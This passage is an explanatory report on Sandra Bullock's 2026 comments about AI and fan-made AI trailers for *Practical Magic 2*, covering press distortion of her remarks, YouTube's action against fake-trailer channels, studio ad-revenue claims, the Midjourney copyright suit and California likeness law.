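# Sandra Bullock's Call for Hollywood to "Lean Into" AI

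## What Bullock said and how it was reported

Sandra Bullock is an Oscar-winning American actress and film producer. On 16 April 2026, during an on-stage interview in New York, she was asked about film trailers that members of the public had made with AI, using her face. She said of AI that "it's here" and that "we have to lean into it", and warned in the same answer that some people would use it for evil. By the next day, news outlets in the United States, India and Pakistan were reporting her answer, often as advice to Hollywood to adopt the technology. The timing was sensitive because the Hollywood unions were negotiating new AI terms in their contracts, as No Film School's *Sandra Bullock Wants You to Make AI Your "Friend"* (2026) pointed out.

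Generative AI is software that learns from large collections of existing work to produce new text, images, sound or video on request. Much of the argument about it in film concerns likeness, meaning a person's recognisable face, body or voice. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video, image or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. George Clooney described one in TechRadar's *'I've seen AIs of me sitting with Obama'*, in which he and Barack Obama talk about "insane things" they never did. By this definition, a convincing trailer that puts Bullock in scenes she never played is also a deepfake, even if a fan made it out of affection for the film.

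### The summit and the people on stage

The business news channel CNBC holds its Changemakers Summit to honour the women on its yearly list of leaders. CNBC (2026) published the third list, of fifty women, in February and said the list was inspired by *When Women Lead*, a book by Julia Boorstin, the channel's senior media and technology correspondent. Boorstin interviewed Bullock together with Pam Abdy, who was on the list and was then co-chair and chief executive of the Warner Bros. Motion Picture Group, which she ran with Michael De Luca. The group included Warner Bros. Pictures, New Line Cinema, the films based on DC comics and an animation studio, according to Los Angeles Business Journal's *LA500 2025* (2025).

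Abdy was the scheduled speaker. Bullock was not on the line-up that CNBC (2026) announced in March, but Boorstin brought her out as a surprise guest for the closing panel. She had come to support Abdy, whose studio had made Bullock's new film, *Practical Magic 2*. The film is a sequel to a 1998 romantic fantasy about two sisters who are witches, and Warner Bros. released it in the United States on 10 September 2026. Bullock and Nicole Kidman play the sisters and produced the film with Denise Di Novi.

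Bullock therefore had two interests in the trailers. She was the performer whose face the fans had used, and as a producer she stood to gain from any sign that people wanted to see the film. She told Boorstin that she enjoyed producing more than being in front of the camera. Most of the conversation covered Abdy's way of running a studio, working while raising children, and how the sequel came about. AI came up only in the second half, in a handful of questions.

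### The exchange about AI

The fullest record is the unofficial transcript that CNBC (2026) released on 17 April. Just before AI came up, Abdy had been praising user-generated content about films, such as fans' re-creations of a scene from the vampire film *Sinners*. Boorstin replied that AI tools had changed what fans could make. She said that anyone searching for a *Practical Magic 2* trailer would find only AI-generated ones, with AI-generated versions of Bullock and Kidman. The studio had shown its own teaser that week at CinemaCon, the cinema industry's convention in Las Vegas, but had not yet released it. Abdy had heard about the AI-generated trailers from a colleague the day before but had not watched any. She called them "not great" but "exciting", as a sign that people wanted the film.

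Boorstin then asked Bullock whether, as an actor, she found it "weird" that people were using AI "to create big trailers with your image".

Bullock's reply runs to fewer than 160 words. She opens with a joke, "there could be worse with my image", then admits that she had not seen the trailers. She had seen AI pictures of herself with her children, which made her laugh. She had also apologised to the children for the pictures, because she had hidden their faces for so long and somebody had now, it seems, chosen faces for them. Libby Emmons of The Post Millennial published a separate version of the answer in *Sandra Bullock says we must 'befriend' AI and 'lean into it'*. In that version, Bullock refers to an "AI meme" at this point, which suggests joke images shared online rather than film clips.

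The passage that drew the headlines came right after the apology. "But it's here," Bullock said, adding that "we" have to observe it, understand it, lean into it, and use it "in a really constructive and creative way". At the start of her answer, "it" meant the trailers, but by this point it meant AI in general, with the family pictures as the transition between the two.

Bullock then said "make it our friend rather than" and broke off. "Rather than our enemy" and "rather than fight it" would both be natural endings, but the first expresses a hope about how AI turns out, while the second is advice to stop resisting. She went on to say that "we" must be "incredibly cautious" about AI and keep an eye on it, since some people "will use it for evil and not good". She gave no example of such evil, but the warning's placement matters because she interrupted her own advice to befriend AI to give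 it.

She then said she felt "there's a place for it" and joked that she wished "mine were better", presumably meaning the AI versions of herself. The two versions of the quote differ on her next few words, and neither makes much sense, so this report draws no conclusions from them. She ended by repeating that AI is here and that we have to "just be friends in some dark way", or, in Emmons's version, "befriend it in some dark way". She did not explain "dark", but so soon after the warning, it sounds like an admission that the friendship would be uneasy. Abdy added, "Acknowledge it and understand it," and Bullock said yes.

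Boorstin asked Abdy about strategy. Abdy agreed that AI was here and said the studio had to look at it as a tool, including in production, and specifically as "a tool for the storytellers". She added that the technology was changing every day and that "we as a community" had to acknowledge it, understand it, learn about it and move forward. This is a thin account of a studio's strategy. Abdy named no production that was using AI and no limit on its use, and she put the central matter, how AI would help film-makers make better films, as a question. Her answer is also of little use for understanding Warner Bros. today. *Warner Film Chiefs Mike De Luca and Pam Abdy to Exit* (Ray and Waxman, 2026) reported in October that the two were leaving ahead of the studio's merger with Paramount, and *Pam Abdy and Michael De Luca to Form New Production Label* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 30 November that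 they were moving to Netflix.

### What the answer commits her to

Taken literally, Bullock's answer commits her to little. She had not seen the trailers, so she did not judge them. She named no AI product, no stage of film-making where she would want one used, and no rule for studios or fans to follow. Her plainest statement in AI's favour, that there is a place for it, would be true if a single use were acceptable. An actor who would let AI tidy up the background of a shot but refuse any computer-made copy of a performer could say the same, and so could a producer who wanted to fill a cast with AI-made characters. Bullock also did not say that she objected to the trailers or that anyone should ask before using her face.

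It is equally unclear whom Bullock meant by "we" when she said "we have to" six times. The film industry is the most likely answer, since a producer was speaking beside the head of a studio, and Abdy's phrase about "a community" suggests that she took it that way. But the passage comes straight after a story about a mother and her children turning up in AI pictures, so "we" could also include parents, who would all have a duty to watch and understand a technology that others may misuse. Reporters mostly took her to mean the industry. IANS's *Sandra Bullock says Hollywood should be more open to AI* does so in its headline. A second report from the same Indian news agency, *Sandra Bullock on AI*, borrowed wording from the trade publication Deadline, in which the people who have to lean in are "her fellow movie and TV professionals". Geo News (2026) described her as "urging Hollywood to embrace"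 AI. These readings are reasonable, but narrower than what she said.

To "lean into" something ordinarily means to stop holding back from it and go along with it willingly. The phrase can cover anything from good-humoured resignation to real enthusiasm. Bullock used it twice more in the same interview, which helps show what she meant.

The first time she used the phrase, Bullock was explaining why she had agreed to the sequel after years away from Warner Bros. She said timing is there for a reason, if you "just lean into it a little bit". In practice this had meant turning the film down. She said three times that the moment "wasn't right", until one day she had an idea of what the film could be. The second time, she was talking about having just joined Instagram and how badly she might get it wrong. She said the mistakes would come and she was "just going to lean into that". Both times, she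 meant accepting without a struggle something she expected to happen whatever she did, rather than taking up a tool.

This favours the mildest reading of her advice on AI, which is that people should accept it. Her repeated "it's here" and the "dark" friendship also fit that reading. The Express Tribune's *After Reese Withserspoon, Sandra Bullock makes bold AI call* (2026) reported her advice as encouragement to accept the technology "rather than resist it", although Bullock left her sentence unfinished and those last words were supplied for her. The A.V. Club's *Ignoring her time in The Net*, a mocking piece whose title refers to her 1995 thriller about computer crime, described her as making peace with "our AI overlords".

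Bullock's remarks went beyond acceptance, though, because she also spoke of observing and understanding AI, which nobody needs to do merely to put up with it. A month later Good Morning America said she had "advocated for AI understanding", and the transcript supports this reading best. She asked for understanding outright, without conditions, and her call for caution and awareness asks for much the same. She also agreed when Abdy summarized her view as "acknowledge it and understand it". No Film School went further and drew a point about agency from her remarks, arguing that film-makers who do not understand AI cannot control how others use it on their projects. That argument is sensible, but Bullock herself said nothing about control.

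The interpretation that Bullock told Hollywood to adopt AI rests mainly on her statement that "we have to use it" constructively and creatively. Her wording gives this interpretation some support, since "use" is stronger than "accept" or "understand". Depending on which words are stressed, however, she may have meant either that everyone must use AI or that those who use it must do so constructively. The second meaning is somewhat more likely, because her warning almost immediately afterward contrasts good uses with evil ones. In that case, she was describing how people ought to use AI and leaving open how many of them should.

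Bullock's account of joining Instagram may be a rough guide to what she meant by "lean into it". If so, she meant something closer to cautious adoption than enthusiasm. She had been on social media quietly for some time, "just to learn and shop", but was reluctant to have a public account. She said that she never jumps on anything and needs a plan, and she took advice from a company that had helped friends of hers. When she did join, she chose to post about the film and the people behind it, with no selfies or make-up tutorials. She did not compare this with AI herself, and she could have declined to open an Instagram account, whereas she had no say in the AI pictures of her children.

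### How the coverage changed the answer

Few readers will have seen the full answer. BusinessGhana's *Actress Sandra Bullock supports AI* quoted her at length, including the unfinished "rather than", and TheWrap's *Sandra Bullock Hasn't Seen Those AI Trailers for 'Practical Magic 2'* was unusual in opening with the fact that she had not watched the AI trailers. Other reports quoted two or three sentences. The table shows which parts of the answer six reports included.

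| Report | Had not seen the trailers | AI pictures of her children | "rather than" | "in some dark way" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmons | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| BusinessGhana | dropped | dropped | kept | kept |
| TheWrap | kept | dropped | dropped | kept |
| Geo News | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| No Film School | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| The A.V. Club | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |

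All six reports kept the warning about evil, so the press did not turn a cautious answer into an endorsement. The cuts mostly removed her hesitation. The shorter versions put a full stop after "make it our friend", which makes Bullock sound more settled in her view than she did on stage.

Several outlets cut Bullock's story about her children and joined her opening joke to the word "sorry", so that she appears to apologise for a quip about her image, or perhaps for the arrival of AI. In the transcript, about forty words separate the two, and the apology belongs to the story about her children. Deccan Chronicle, quoting Deadline, printed an ellipsis after "Sorry", where nothing is missing, but none before it, where the story was cut. The cut also removes her answer's only example of AI affecting people who are not public figures. Gulf News' *Sandra Bullock on AI in Hollywood* rearranged a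 different sentence, so that we are to make AI our friend "in a really constructive and creative way". This version omits the words "use it", which are the best evidence that she was recommending use at all.

TheWrap also altered the question. In its paraphrase, Boorstin asked whether it was weird to see people using Bullock's image and likeness "without her consent", but Boorstin did not mention consent. Although the addition is probably accurate, since the trailers were unofficial, it changes the sense of Bullock's reply, "there could be worse". She was shrugging off something strange. TheWrap's wording makes her seem to be making light of the unauthorised use of her face, which a reader might take for permission. Nobody on stage asked Bullock about permission, so the interview is poor evidence of what she thinks about it.

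Some reports also put the remarks in the wrong city. Bullock and Kidman appeared at CinemaCon in Las Vegas on Tuesday 14 April, two days before the summit in New York, and AARP gives both dates correctly. Ground News' *'We Have to Lean Into It'*, a summary on a news aggregation site, places the whole discussion at CinemaCon on the Tuesday, with Boorstin as moderator. No Film School names both events and writes that Bullock was "confronted with" the trailers during a press segment for the film, although she told Boorstin that she had not seen them. The mistake is understandable because Bullock was promoting the same film in both places, but it makes an unscripted reply at an event about women in business look like part of a studio presentation to cinema owners.

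No later remark by Bullock about AI has surfaced in coverage of the film's release, so her answer of 16 April is the best available guide to her view. In September, The News International's *Sandra Bullock opens up on how Hollywood has changed* (2026) reported her comments to *Interview* magazine that actors now have more control over their careers than they once did. A longer press-tour interview that month, Action News Jax's *For Sandra Bullock and Nicole Kidman, 'Practical Magic 2' heals old wounds* (2026), covers the harsh reception of the first film, the word "witch" and the cost of rebuilding the sisters' house, but does not mention AI.

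## AI-made fan trailers and who profits from them

An AI-made trailer is an unofficial film trailer made wholly or partly with generative AI, often showing real actors in scenes they never performed. Boorstin called many of the *Practical Magic 2* trailers "fan-generated", which may be right, but the best-known channels making such trailers were businesses. For a time, several Hollywood studios collected advertising money from these channels' videos, including Warner Bros. Discovery, the parent company of Abdy's studio.

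### How AI changed the fan trailer

An official teaser is a short advertisement that a studio cuts from its own footage and releases when it chooses. Fans have released unofficial trailers for about twenty years. *Fake and fan film trailers as incarnations of audience anticipation and desire*, a scholarly article that predates the AI versions, distinguishes recut trailers, which rearrange existing footage, from original-footage trailers, for which people film something new. In "The Shining Recut" (2006), an editor rearranged footage from Stanley Kubrick's horror film to make it look like a heart-warming family comedy. For "Minesweeper—The Movie" (2007), the comedy website CollegeHumor shot a mock trailer for a film of the computer puzzle game. Original-footage trailers are typically either parodies like this one or trailers for invented sequels or spin-offs.

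AI-made trailers contain scenes that nobody filmed and show real stars who took no part in them. Some are parodies, which work only if the viewer knows the trailer is a joke. Many of the popular ones, however, were made to look as much like real trailers as possible.

Fake trailers fooled people before AI. *Inside the strange, enthusiastic world of YouTube’s fake trailer community* (MacNeill, 2023) describes a small group of editors who had spent a decade making "concept trailers", which show what a coming film might look like. The trailers both delighted and duped fans, and each one took hours to make. With an image generator, an editor can request a shot instead of searching existing footage for one in which the right actor does roughly the right thing.

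To make an AI trailer, an editor picks a film that people are already looking up and gathers any real material available, such as clips from an official trailer or an earlier film in the series. The editor creates pictures of the missing scenes by describing them to an image generator such as Midjourney, then animates the pictures with a video tool. A voice generator such as ElevenLabs can supply narration or dialogue. Some newer systems, such as Google's Veo, generate video and sound together. The editor then adds music and titles and uploads the trailer under a name people are likely to search for. PetaPixel's *How Movie Studios Cash In on Fake AI Movie ‘Trailers’ on YouTube* (2025) likened the busiest channels to an assembly line.

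AI-made trailers can spread even when the pictures are imperfect. In *The Rise And Fall Of AI-Generated Trailers*, Johnston recalled a clip for *Jurassic World: Rebirth* that spread widely on X in December 2024. It looked as if someone had secretly filmed it in a cinema, which helped to excuse the poor quality. The clip was clearly fake only when Scarlett Johansson's character grew scales and asked whether she was turning into a dinosaur.

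Timing helps these videos as much as realism does. People start searching for a trailer when they hear about a film, which may be long before the studio releases one. Until then, a fake with the right title has no official video to compete with. Paste's *YouTube May Finally Be Cracking Down* made this point about a fake trailer for a fifth *John Wick* film, which the series' creators had discussed but nobody had confirmed. Similarly, the teaser for *Practical Magic 2* was not yet public in April 2026, so anyone searching for a trailer was bound to find something else. Boorstin's "all you will find" was a passing remark rather than a count, but it fits what one would expect.

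### Screen Culture and KH Studio

The YouTube channels Screen Culture, from India, and KH Studio, from Georgia, made AI trailers notorious. Together they had more than two million subscribers and over a billion views, according to heise's *YouTube bans two popular channels over AI-generated fake trailers*. Screen Culture, the larger of the two, began in 2018. Net Influencer, which covers the business of online video, reported that the channel's audience had doubled in two years after it adopted AI tools, including Midjourney and ElevenLabs.

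Screen Culture's founder, Nikhil P. Chaudhari, employed a team of about twelve, who mixed clips from official trailers with AI-generated images and released many versions of the same trailer. They uploaded 23 trailers for the Marvel film *The Fantastic Four: First Steps*. Some ranked above the official one in YouTube's search results, so a studio could not count on the real trailer to displace the fakes. KH Studio's videos were more speculative. One put Henry Cavill and Margot Robbie in a James Bond film, which was more a casting fantasy than an imitation of a trailer viewers were waiting for.

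In 2024, a French television station picked up one of Screen Culture's *Superman* trailers, apparently believing it was real, according to Film Stories' *YouTube has deleted two major channels which specialised in fake film trailers*.

In March 2025 Deadline reported that studios had been collecting the advertising money from AI-made fan trailers instead of having them taken down. Tubefilter's *Hollywood studios were claiming AdSense revenue from YouTube’s deluge of AI slop* (2025) listed Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount and Sony among them. ("AI slop" is a common insult for cheap, mass-produced AI material.) Deadline had seen emails in which Warner Bros. Discovery claimed the revenue from Screen Culture's trailers for *Superman* and the television series *House of the Dragon*, and Sony did the same with fake trailers for *Spider-Man* and *Kraven the Hunter*. James Gunn, the director of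 *Superman*, had posted about the fakes in October 2024. Engadget's *Movie studios have been making serious money from AI slop on YouTube* guessed that he did not know Warner Bros. Discovery was profiting from them.

SAG-AFTRA, the union of US film, television and radio performers, called the practice a "race to the bottom". The union had good reason to worry, because a studio that earns money from the fakes has less incentive to object to them. Performers who dislike seeing invented versions of themselves might otherwise expect the studio to object on their behalf, since it owns the film and employs lawyers to protect it.

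Within days of Deadline's report, YouTube suspended both channels from its Partner Program, through which channels earn advertising money. This also cut off the studios' income from them. TechRadar's *Hollywood studios can't make money from AI-powered fake movie trailers on YouTube* set out the rules the channels had broken. A channel that borrows other people's material must add something original, and it may not mislead viewers or make videos for the "sole purpose of getting views".

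More suspensions followed in May 2025, according to press reports collected in the OECD's *YouTube Demonetizes Channels for AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailers*, an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents. The entry's AI-generated summary attributes the suspensions partly to complaints from studios. That is hard to reconcile with studios having claimed the money, and Engadget's explanation that YouTube was responding to Deadline's reporting is more convincing.

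The two channels got back into the programme by adding labels such as "fan-made content". They had earlier used labels such as "concept trailer" and "parody", and had reportedly removed them once a video was gaining views. After YouTube readmitted them, they dropped the labels again. YouTube deleted both channels in December 2025. TheWrap's *YouTube Terminates 2 Channels Over Fake AI Movie Trailers* quotes YouTube spokesman Jack Malon as saying that they had "reverted to clear violations of our spam and misleading metadata policies". Metadata here means a video's title, description and tags.

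YouTube's stated reason was therefore false labelling. Malon did not say that the channels had used AI improperly or that they needed the actors' permission. The same videos, honestly labelled, would not have broken the rule he cited, and several channels continued to make them that way. Film Stories found three other channels with recent trailers for *Fast X: Part 2*, a film it believed nobody had written yet, and most of those videos had "concept" or "fan trailer" in the title.

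Since then YouTube has acted against mass-produced AI video. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported that by June 2026 it had removed 16 channels with a total of 4.7 billion views and was testing surveys that ask viewers to identify AI slop. Some creators who don't show their faces in their videos complained that the crackdown was hurting them too. Pal (2026), in *New YouTube guidelines are looking to end AI slop and clickbait traps*, reported that in July YouTube tightened its rules on earning money from "inauthentic content", meaning low-effort videos made in bulk. McClure (2026), in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*, confirmed in August that AI-generated videos could still stay if they followed the rules. None of these measures targets trailers specifically, and Boorstin's search, four months after the two channels disappeared, suggests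 that others had replaced them.

### How a studio claims the money

Rights holders usually make money from someone else's video through an ad-revenue claim, which lets them take the advertising money instead of having the video removed. On YouTube, large rights holders mostly do this through a system called Content ID. A studio gives YouTube reference copies of its films, trailers and soundtracks. YouTube's software converts each one into a digital fingerprint and compares new uploads with the whole collection. When it finds a match, it follows the instruction the studio chose in advance, which can be to block the video, leave it up and track its viewing figures, or leave it up and claim the revenue. The uploader receives a notice and can dispute the claim.

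Content ID looks for copied pictures and sound, so it can miss a video that merely resembles a film. Screen Culture's trailers were easy to catch because they contained official clips. A trailer made entirely of AI-generated shots might match nothing, so someone at the studio would have to find and claim it by hand. Fake *Practical Magic 2* trailers in April 2026 could not have borrowed from a teaser that the public had not seen. They could have borrowed scenes or music from the 1998 film, which Content ID might well have recognised. It is not known whether Warner Bros. claimed money from any of them.

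Suppose a fake trailer starring an AI-generated Bullock gets two million views, and advertisers pay $5 per thousand views, or $10,000 in total. YouTube keeps 45%, or $4,500, and the studio's decision determines who is entitled to the remaining $5,500.

| Studio's choice (all figures invented) | YouTube | Channel | Studio | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the video alone | $4,500 | $5,500 | $0 | $0 |
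| Claim the revenue | $4,500 | $0 | $5,500 | $0 |
| Block the video at once | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The actor gets nothing in any row, even though her face may be why people clicked. A claim rests on the studio's copyright in the film, and the system has no step for calculating a performer's share. Her contract could entitle her to one, or the studio could choose to pay her, but the claim itself does not require it to.

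The table also shows why a studio might tolerate a video it dislikes. Blocking the trailer gives up $5,500, while claiming the money takes almost no effort and also stops the channel from profiting. The studio has to weigh these benefits against the harm of letting viewers mistake a bad imitation for its film, which is much harder to estimate. The real sums are not public, and Engadget had no figures for what the studios earned, so the money may have mattered less to them than the headlines implied.

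### Whether the trailers show demand

Abdy did not mention money on stage. She said the trailers meant "there's a desire for it" and that people wanted "to come and play with the movie". She has a point, since people rarely look up trailers for films that don't interest them, and a channel that depends on views has little reason to imitate a film nobody is looking up. Chaudhari went further, arguing that his videos promote the films and so create demand rather than only reveal it.

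When a fan had to spend hours editing a trailer by hand, the result was decent evidence that at least one person cared a good deal about the film. An AI-made trailer is weaker evidence because it takes far less work, and 23 versions from one company don't show that 23 people care about the film. View counts are a better guide, but many of those viewers were presumably looking for the real trailer. Their clicks show interest in the film but provide little evidence of whether they enjoyed the fake. Neither Abdy nor Boorstin gave viewing figures for the *Practical Magic 2* trailers.

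Earlier in the interview, Abdy had given stronger evidence of demand, from people who had seen the original film and put effort into celebrating it. According to CNBC's transcript, she described fans holding midnight margarita parties, dressing as the film's witches for bridal showers and wearing the same costumes at Halloween, when the film regularly rises to the top of the list on the streaming service HBO Max.

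The user-generated content Abdy praised was of the same sort. Audiences dressed up to see *Barbie*, and fans of *Sinners* re-enacted the scene in which the vampires come to the door. She and De Luca call this "participatory theater", and she said they love it when an audience "feels like they have ownership of a film". AI-made fan trailers are similar in that people make something of their own from a studio's film. But fans who dress up for a screening have usually bought tickets, and nobody will mistake a fan playing a vampire for Michael B. Jordan, the star of *Sinners*. An AI-made trailer uses the actors' faces rather than the fans' own, and it can take the place of the studio's advertisement in search results. A trailer that is clearly labelled and made for fun would be much closer to what Abdy had in mind.

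The film's release did not settle the question. *Practical Magic 2* opened at No. 1 in North America with an estimated $30 million in its first weekend, the low end of Warner Bros.' forecast of $30 million to $35 million, according to Associated Press' *‘Practical Magic 2’ conjures a No. 1 box office debut* (2026). It opened to $46 million worldwide. Fuster (2026), in *'Practical Magic 2' Kicks Off Fall Box Office With $30 Million Opening*, judged that the film still had to earn more in cinemas to make a profit there on its reported $75 million budget.

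Neither the film's number one opening nor its place at the low end of the forecast shows whether the fake trailers helped or hurt, because nobody knows what the film would have earned without them. The forecast can't fill that gap, since Warner Bros. presumably based it on public interest before the release, which would already have reflected any effect of the trailers.

Other factors also make it hard to isolate the trailers' effect on ticket sales. Only 37% of critics on the review site Rotten Tomatoes were favourable, while cinema audiences gave the film a B+ in exit polls by the research firm CinemaScore. Its core audience was women who had loved the original, many of whom would probably have come regardless of any trailers they saw on YouTube. Measuring the trailers' effect would mean comparing similar films with and without them, or at least asking ticket buyers what they had watched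 and whether they had believed it.

### The lawsuit against Midjourney

Warner Bros. Discovery has been much less tolerant of a company that makes the tools. In September 2025, about six months after Deadline's report, the studio sued Midjourney for copyright infringement in federal court in Los Angeles. The complaint, *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025), opens by listing famous characters the studio owns, starting with Superman and Batman. It accuses Midjourney of copying the studio's work itself (direct infringement) and of being responsible for copying by its subscribers (secondary infringement).

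Warner Bros alleges that Midjourney trained its service on stolen works, knowing this was wrong, so that subscribers could put the studio's characters in "every imaginable scene". According to Cyprus Mail's *Warner Bros sues Midjourney over AI use of copyrighted characters* (2025), the studio says Midjourney once blocked subscribers from making videos out of many infringing images, then lifted the block in August 2025 and called the change an "improvement".

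Superman is also the subject of one of the Screen Culture trailers whose revenue Warner Bros. Discovery had claimed. Net Influencer and PetaPixel both named Midjourney among that channel's tools. The studio may therefore have earned money from images made with the service it later sued, although neither outlet linked Midjourney to that trailer, and heise described the channels' tools as unknown.

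The two positions are consistent as a matter of copyright, though they look hypocritical. By claiming the advertising money and suing Midjourney, the studio asserted that it owns the characters and that others may not profit from them without its permission. YouTube gave it an easy way to collect money from the trailers. Midjourney sells subscriptions to a service that, according to the studio, it built on work taken without permission. The studio cannot easily present the lawsuit as a stand against AI imitations in general, since it had willingly earned money from some of them.

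The case is still some way from a trial. In November 2025, Judge John Kronstadt approved an agreement to join it to an earlier suit by Disney and Universal, according to PacerMonitor's docket for *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*. Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025) reports that both sides in the earlier suit had already proposed timetables running well into 2027, with a trial of about 14 court days.

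Midjourney's main defence is fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. To support this defence, the company asked for documents about the studios' own use of AI, and the court granted part of the request in June 2026. The studios have to disclose where they approved AI-generated images or videos of the disputed works for the public, because this bears on whether Midjourney is damaging their market. They don't have to disclose AI work that is not meant for the public. Tushnet (2026), a law professor, notes in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that the court gave little weight to the argument that "everybody else is doing it".

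The ruling did not address revenue from fan trailers. Midjourney might argue that a studio that earns money from such videos has not suffered much from them. The studio could answer that its claims prove there is a market for these images and that Midjourney should pay to enter it.

Midjourney is also trying to narrow the case. In July it asked the court to reject the claim that it is liable for its subscribers' copying. It argues that an online service is not responsible merely because some customers misuse it, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Midjourney relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision about the internet provider Cox. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios replied in August that Midjourney was misreading that decision, which they say still allows claims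 against a business that deliberately promotes infringement. If Midjourney wins on this point, the claim about its own copying will remain.

On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model, along with the training data for its video model. The material will go into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts, and a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. Judge Kronstadt had not ruled on the July motion when PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) appeared in mid-October.

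Even if the studios won completely, an actor in Bullock's position would benefit little, because they are suing over copyright in films and characters. Warner Bros.' copyright in *Practical Magic* does not give it ownership of her face.

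## Who controls an actor's image

Bullock's joke that "there could be worse with my image" implies that the AI-made trailers do little harm compared with other possible uses of her image. It doesn't settle whether their makers should have asked her first, since an actor could laugh at such a trailer and still think they should have.

### Consent, harm and deception

A video that uses an actor's face raises three questions that are easily confused: whether she agreed to it, whether she lost money, work, reputation or privacy because of it, and whether viewers thought it was real. The answer to one doesn't settle the others, as these invented cases show. One of them involves a digital replica, a computer-made version of a particular real performer.

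| Video | Did she consent? | Did it harm her? | Did it deceive viewers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fan's trailer, labelled as AI, that she finds funny | No | Probably not | No |
| The same trailer without the label | No | Perhaps a little | Probably some |
| A studio's digital replica doing a stunt, as her contract allows | Yes | No | Yes, as film effects usually do |
| A labelled AI video made to humiliate her | No | Yes | No |
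| An AI advertisement she licensed and now regrets | Yes | Yes | No |

Bullock's joke is only about harm to herself. She can forgive a trailer-maker for using her face, but she cannot forgive him on behalf of viewers who thought the trailer was real. She also cannot forgive him on behalf of Kidman, whose face was in the same trailers and who was not on stage to be asked.

### The right of publicity

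American law deals with consent mainly through the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their name and likeness. This right exists mostly under state law, so its strength varies by state. Copyright separately protects works such as films, scripts and recordings rather than faces.

Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. A public figure must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A fake interview in which Bullock insults Kidman might qualify, but a flattering fake trailer would not, even if many people believed it was real.

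California has two versions of the right of publicity. Under one, section 3344 of the Civil Code, Bullock would have to show that someone knowingly used her name, voice, photograph or likeness on a product, or to advertise or sell something, without her consent. The use must also be directly connected to the commercial purpose. If she won, she could recover $750 or her actual losses, whichever was greater, plus any profits from the use.

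California's judges developed the other version. Under it, an actor must show that the defendant used her identity to his own advantage, "commercially or otherwise", without her consent, and that this injured her. The words "or otherwise" make it broader than the statute, since the defendant need not have been selling anything.

Free speech limits both versions, because otherwise nobody could make a film about a living person without permission. The California Supreme Court set out its main test in 2001, in a case about T-shirts with a charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act. The test protects a work if the artist has added enough to turn the likeness into something new. The drawing was skilful but literal, so the artist lost. Two years later the same court ruled that the test protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human, half-worm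 villains.

Two later rulings by California appeal courts could support opposite conclusions about AI-made trailers. In 2011, one court allowed the rock band No Doubt to sue over a video game with realistic computer versions of its members. The game showed them performing songs, which was what had made them famous. An AI-made Bullock acting in a film scene seems similar. In 2018, another court rejected Olivia de Havilland's claim over a television drama in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her. It held that film-makers do not need a real person's permission to portray them. A trailer-maker could argue that a trailer also tells a story, but Zeta-Jones used her own face, and viewers knew they were watching an actress.

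### A stranger posts a trailer

Suppose a stranger makes an AI trailer for *Practical Magic 2* with Bullock's face in most of the scenes. He posts it on YouTube without a label and earns $5,500, the channel's share in the earlier example.

Bullock could sue him under California law, if it applies. She could easily prove that he used her likeness knowingly and without consent. Proving a commercial use would be harder. Under the statute, advertising around material does not by itself make consent necessary, so a court would have to decide how directly her face was connected to the advertising. She could argue that people clicked because of her face. He would reply that the trailer is a creative work, and each side could cite parts of the two appeal rulings. She would also have to find him. The two best-known trailer channels operated from India and Georgia, and an American judgment is hard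 to collect abroad.

If she could show no losses, she would recover at most $6,250, the $750 minimum plus his $5,500. But a court may count her usual fee as a loss, and for a star of her standing that could be far more than the trailer earned.

Warner Bros. could act faster, but only to protect its own property. If the trailer contained clips or music from the first film, the studio could claim the revenue or send a copyright notice to have the video removed. It might also object to the use of its characters, or of a logo that made the trailer look official. Film contracts usually let a studio use an actor's likeness in publicity, but this does not ordinarily give it the actor's right to sue others for using that likeness. Bullock could ask the studio to enforce its copyright on her behalf, but it would have no general duty to agree.

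YouTube could leave the trailer up, label it, stop it from earning money or remove it, but the law gives the company little reason to act over the use of Bullock's face. Section 230, a federal law, shields online services from most claims over what their users post. It has an exception for intellectual property, but courts disagree about whether this covers state rights such as the right of publicity. The federal appeals court for California ruled in 2007 that it does not, while the one for Pennsylvania ruled in 2021 that it does. A service that ignores a valid copyright removal notice, however, risks losing its protection from copyright claims. If the trailer copied ten seconds of a studio's music, the studio might therefore have more power over it than Bullock does.

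A clear AI label would remove most of the deception. It would help the stranger defend against a claim that he falsely implied Bullock's endorsement, and it would matter a lot to YouTube, which deleted the two big trailer channels over misleading labelling. But he would still lack her consent, and California has no general rule that a label excuses using someone's likeness.

Without advertising, the claim under the statute would be very weak, because he would not be selling anything. A claim under judge-made law might survive if the trailer benefited him in some other way, such as by bringing his channel a larger audience. There would be no profits to recover, and his free-speech defence would look stronger, even though Bullock still had not consented.

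A fake product endorsement would give Bullock the strongest case. If an AI-made Bullock recommended a face cream, its creator would be using her likeness to sell something, and free speech law gives little protection to that. In a similar case in 1988, a federal appeals court held that Bette Midler could sue Ford for hiring a singer to imitate her voice in a car advertisement, even though Ford had licensed the song and had not used her name or picture.

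Pictures of Bullock's children would be the most awkward case for the right of publicity. California's statute protects people who are not famous and requires a parent or guardian to consent for a child. But it covers commercial uses, and family pictures shared as a joke don't sell anything. The faces in the pictures Bullock described to CNBC also seem to have been invented, and an invented face may not legally be the child's likeness. Accurate faces would invade the family's privacy much more, since Bullock had spent years hiding her children's faces. Even then the right of publicity would be a poor remedy, because it mainly protects the commercial value of an identity rather than the privacy she wanted for her children.

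### The NO FAKES Act

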